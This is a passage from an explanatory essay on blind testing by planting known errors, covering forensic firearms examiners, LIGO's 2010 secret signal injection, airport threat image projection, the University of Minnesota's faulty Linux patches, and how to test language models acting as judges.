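| Cartridge cases, different guns | 71 | 24 | 47 (66%) | 0 |
| Bullets, different guns | 72 | 13 | 59 (82%) | 0 |

The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But 225 of these 529 verdicts, or 43%, were inconclusive. Neuman and colleagues give 40.3% because they include in the total 29 items unsuitable for comparison.

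They treat an inconclusive verdict as satisfactory if the marks were too poor to support a firmer one. Some of the items were deliberately difficult, and forcing an examiner to choose could produce real errors. They compare such verdicts to a detection limit in chemistry, below which an instrument cannot show whether a substance is present.

That is a reasonable rule for judging an examiner, but it makes a record with no errors much less informative. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have a perfect record too. For pairs from different guns, the same results support three quite different summaries:

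- No false matches in 143 comparisons, if inconclusive verdicts count as satisfactory.
- No false matches in 37 comparisons, if they are left out. Even if the comparisons were independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would then be 7.8%, not 2.1%.
- A failure to rule out a match in 74% of comparisons, if they count as failures.

One bullet could appear in several comparisons, so the comparisons were not independent and both bounds are too low. A reader needs the counts for all three verdicts, separately for matching and non-matching pairs.

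In these counts, examiners also answered "inconclusive" more often when the guns were different than when they were the same, about 13 times as often for cartridge cases and 1.4 times as often for bullets. If the cartridge-case ratio held in real cases, an inconclusive verdict on cartridge cases would be evidence that the guns were different. Neither ratio applies directly to ordinary casework, because the laboratory deliberately chose difficult items.

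Blinding matters particularly when there is a safe answer. An examiner who recognised a blind test could protect her record by answering "inconclusive". In an open test, where the expected answer is nearly always a match or an elimination, she would have a reason to avoid "inconclusive". Neuman and colleagues describe their examiners as unaware of the tests, though Hundl and colleagues had reported that examiners recognised three of the first 25 firearms cases as tests.

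### The sealed envelope

LIGO and Virgo are collaborations that look for gravitational waves, which are disturbances in space, by using lasers to measure tiny changes in the distance between suspended mirrors. In 2009, before anyone had directly detected a wave, the members agreed that a small team could secretly add false signals to the next year's data. The team could add several or none, and would record what it had done in a sealed envelope.

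A false signal of this kind is a positive control, since a working search should find it. According to Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, two LIGO scientists writing in Nautilus, about five people knew the secret, and much of senior management did not. The team used a magnetic field to nudge a mirror as a passing wave would. This left traces in certain data channels, which everyone else promised not to look at.

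On 16 September 2010 the search software reported a strong signal, like that of two massive objects spiralling together. Kanner, who was on call, joined eight colleagues on a conference line, and after half an hour they asked robotic telescopes to look for a flash of light from the same part of the sky. Over the next six months the scientists searched for faults in the instruments and calculated that noise would produce such a signal by chance about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing it, and in March 2011, with about 400 members attending in person or by video, they voted unanimously that the paper was ready. The director then opened the envelope and told them that the signal had been planted.

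If the team had announced the signal beforehand, the scientists could still have tested whether the software found it and measured it correctly, but not whether hundreds of people would agree that the evidence was good enough to publish. Kanner and Weinstein write that before 2011 it was unclear whether any amount of evidence would have satisfied them all. Some members were inclined to explain any signal away because they doubted that the detectors were sensitive enough, while others badly wanted a discovery. Because the signal might be real or planted, the doubters had a reason not to dismiss it and the others had a reason not to accept it too quickly.

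The exercise also exposed mistakes in the planted signal. The scientists had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but according to the envelope, the signal was meant to represent a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. According to LIGO's account, the secret team had used old software with an outdated signal model and a wrong sign at one detector. After correcting for both mistakes, the analysts recovered the intended values.

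This was one strong signal, so it is little evidence of how often the search would miss a weak one. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* lists it as the last of six blind injections or tests of the injection system for signals of this type during the run. The unanimous vote also doesn't show that the collaboration would have rejected a false alarm caused by noise. The main benefit of the exercise was that people had practised the procedure. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, the scientists reused the checklist from 2010. They first had to make sure that nobody had planted this signal too. They quickly ruled out an official test because no secret team was active that week. A fake by a disgruntled insider was harder to rule out, so they checked dozens of data channels and found no sign of one.

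### Planting changes what people find

Airport screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of baggage. Many airports use threat image projection, in which a computer adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener sees something suspicious, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the computer added the item. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the added picture, in case it was hiding something real.

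Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The system added an item to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that it was monitoring them. The average detection rate was below 90% in the first two and a half years and rose over the four-year period. In covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, screeners at the X-ray machines found 79%.

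Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing the covert tests. Projected images are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of them will not necessarily find 90% of real threats.

One reason may be that screeners can recognise some of the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. These figures probably overstate how many fakes screeners notice at work, because the raters were looking for flaws and could have the fictional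 item outlined in red.

Projection also changes how often a screener sees a threat. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Planting errors makes errors more common, so it may improve the performance it is supposed to measure.

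In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with students who searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. In the ordinary trials, 10% of the images contained a T, and the students received no feedback. When the researchers mixed in 50 images that all contained a T and told the students afterwards where each T was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms.

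In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra images contained a T, the students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. A third experiment, which tracked eye movements, showed that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted more often, not because they inspected more shapes. A further experiment suggested that the improvement came from targets seeming more common and not from the feedback alone.

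A programme that plants only one kind of error could therefore make a checker better at finding that kind, which would raise the measured detection rate without improving detection of other kinds. This is another reason to plant many kinds, besides the need for a representative sample.

The experiment does not show how large the effect would be at an airport, because the extra images raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%, much more than a projection rate of 2.9% could. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that airport screeners found more weapons when weapons were common in a set of images, and continued to do better when weapons became rare again. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that such bursts of frequent targets have also increased false alarms. *Comparing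 Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

### Faulty patches sent to Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately faulty patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to study weaknesses in how they review changes. Machek (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, quotes the Linux Technical Advisory Board's finding that the researchers used false identities. The maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, had not agreed to take part.

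LWN, a Linux news site, counts five patches in the project. In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers wrote that three were incorrect and that all three had been stopped during discussion. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the board later confirmed that no faulty code from the project had reached the main version of Linux.

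The harm was therefore wasted work and lost trust. After the project became widely known in April 2021, developers could no longer assume that any faults in the university's other patches were honest mistakes, so they reviewed all the researchers' earlier contributions. The Linux Foundation and the board asked the researchers to disclose every faulty patch and withdraw their paper. The department apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed" in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

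The researchers learned little in return, because even if the maintainers rejected all three patches for their planted faults, that result would be compatible with a false-pass rate of up to 63%.

According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the board recommended an internal review of patches before submission and a guide to good practice, to be written with researchers. The programmes in Houston and at LIGO suggest more specific rules:

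- **Get consent to the programme, but keep the cases secret.** LIGO's members agreed a year ahead that false signals might appear. Linux maintainers could have agreed to receive a few faulty patches over the next year.
- **Tell someone who can stop the test.** This person should not be one of the reviewers, and should be able to withdraw a faulty patch before anyone installs it.
- **Keep planted cases out of real records.** Houston's mock fingerprint cases involve only burglaries and other non-violent crimes, because examiners search those prints in the local database and not in state or federal ones.
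- **Record each planted case beforehand and reveal it on a fixed date.** LIGO's envelope let the scientists separate the false signal from their real data without re-examining everything.
- **Limit the number.** Houston aims for 5% of each section's monthly casework.

Following these rules still takes time and money. LIGO's partners used telescopes, including one in orbit, to look for an event that had not happened. Houston spent about $29,000 on mock toxicology samples in 2018, compared with under $2,000 for open tests in the same section. Its mock firearms and biology cases, however, cost almost nothing in supplies. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to run such a programme.

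### Programs and language models as checkers

An ordinary test suite doesn't need blinding, though its author should finish it before seeing the planted errors.

The studies above measured people, and their results may not carry over to a language model acting as judge or reviewer. A model has no professional record to protect, but its verdict depends on the wording of its instructions. In the experiment with pairs of answers described earlier, stricter instructions raised one judge's ties from 1 to 67 out of 204. Telling a model that "some of these answers contain deliberate errors" could easily have a similar effect. Asking it to list the suspicious passages in a paper also implies that there are some.

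A tester can measure the effect of warning the checker about planted errors more easily with a model than with a person. A person will remember an answer they have already reviewed, but a model that keeps no record of earlier cases can judge the same answers afresh. The tester can run 200 right and 200 wrong answers with the usual instructions, then again with the warning added. The rate of wrong answers accepted and the rate of right answers rejected both matter, because the warning may just make the model reject more answers of both kinds. If the model will not receive the warning in ordinary use, only the first run shows how it will perform there.

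Even without a warning, the test is not blind if the planted errors look artificial. To check this, the tester can give another copy of the model a mixture of planted errors and real mistakes, tell it that every answer is wrong, and ask which ones were planted. The mixture should contain no correct answers, because they would let the model pick out planted errors just by noticing that they are wrong. If the model identifies the planted errors much more often than chance, some recognisable feature distinguishes them, as the neat handwriting did in Houston. The tester should then find out whether the checker rejects them more often than real mistakes of the same kind and difficulty.
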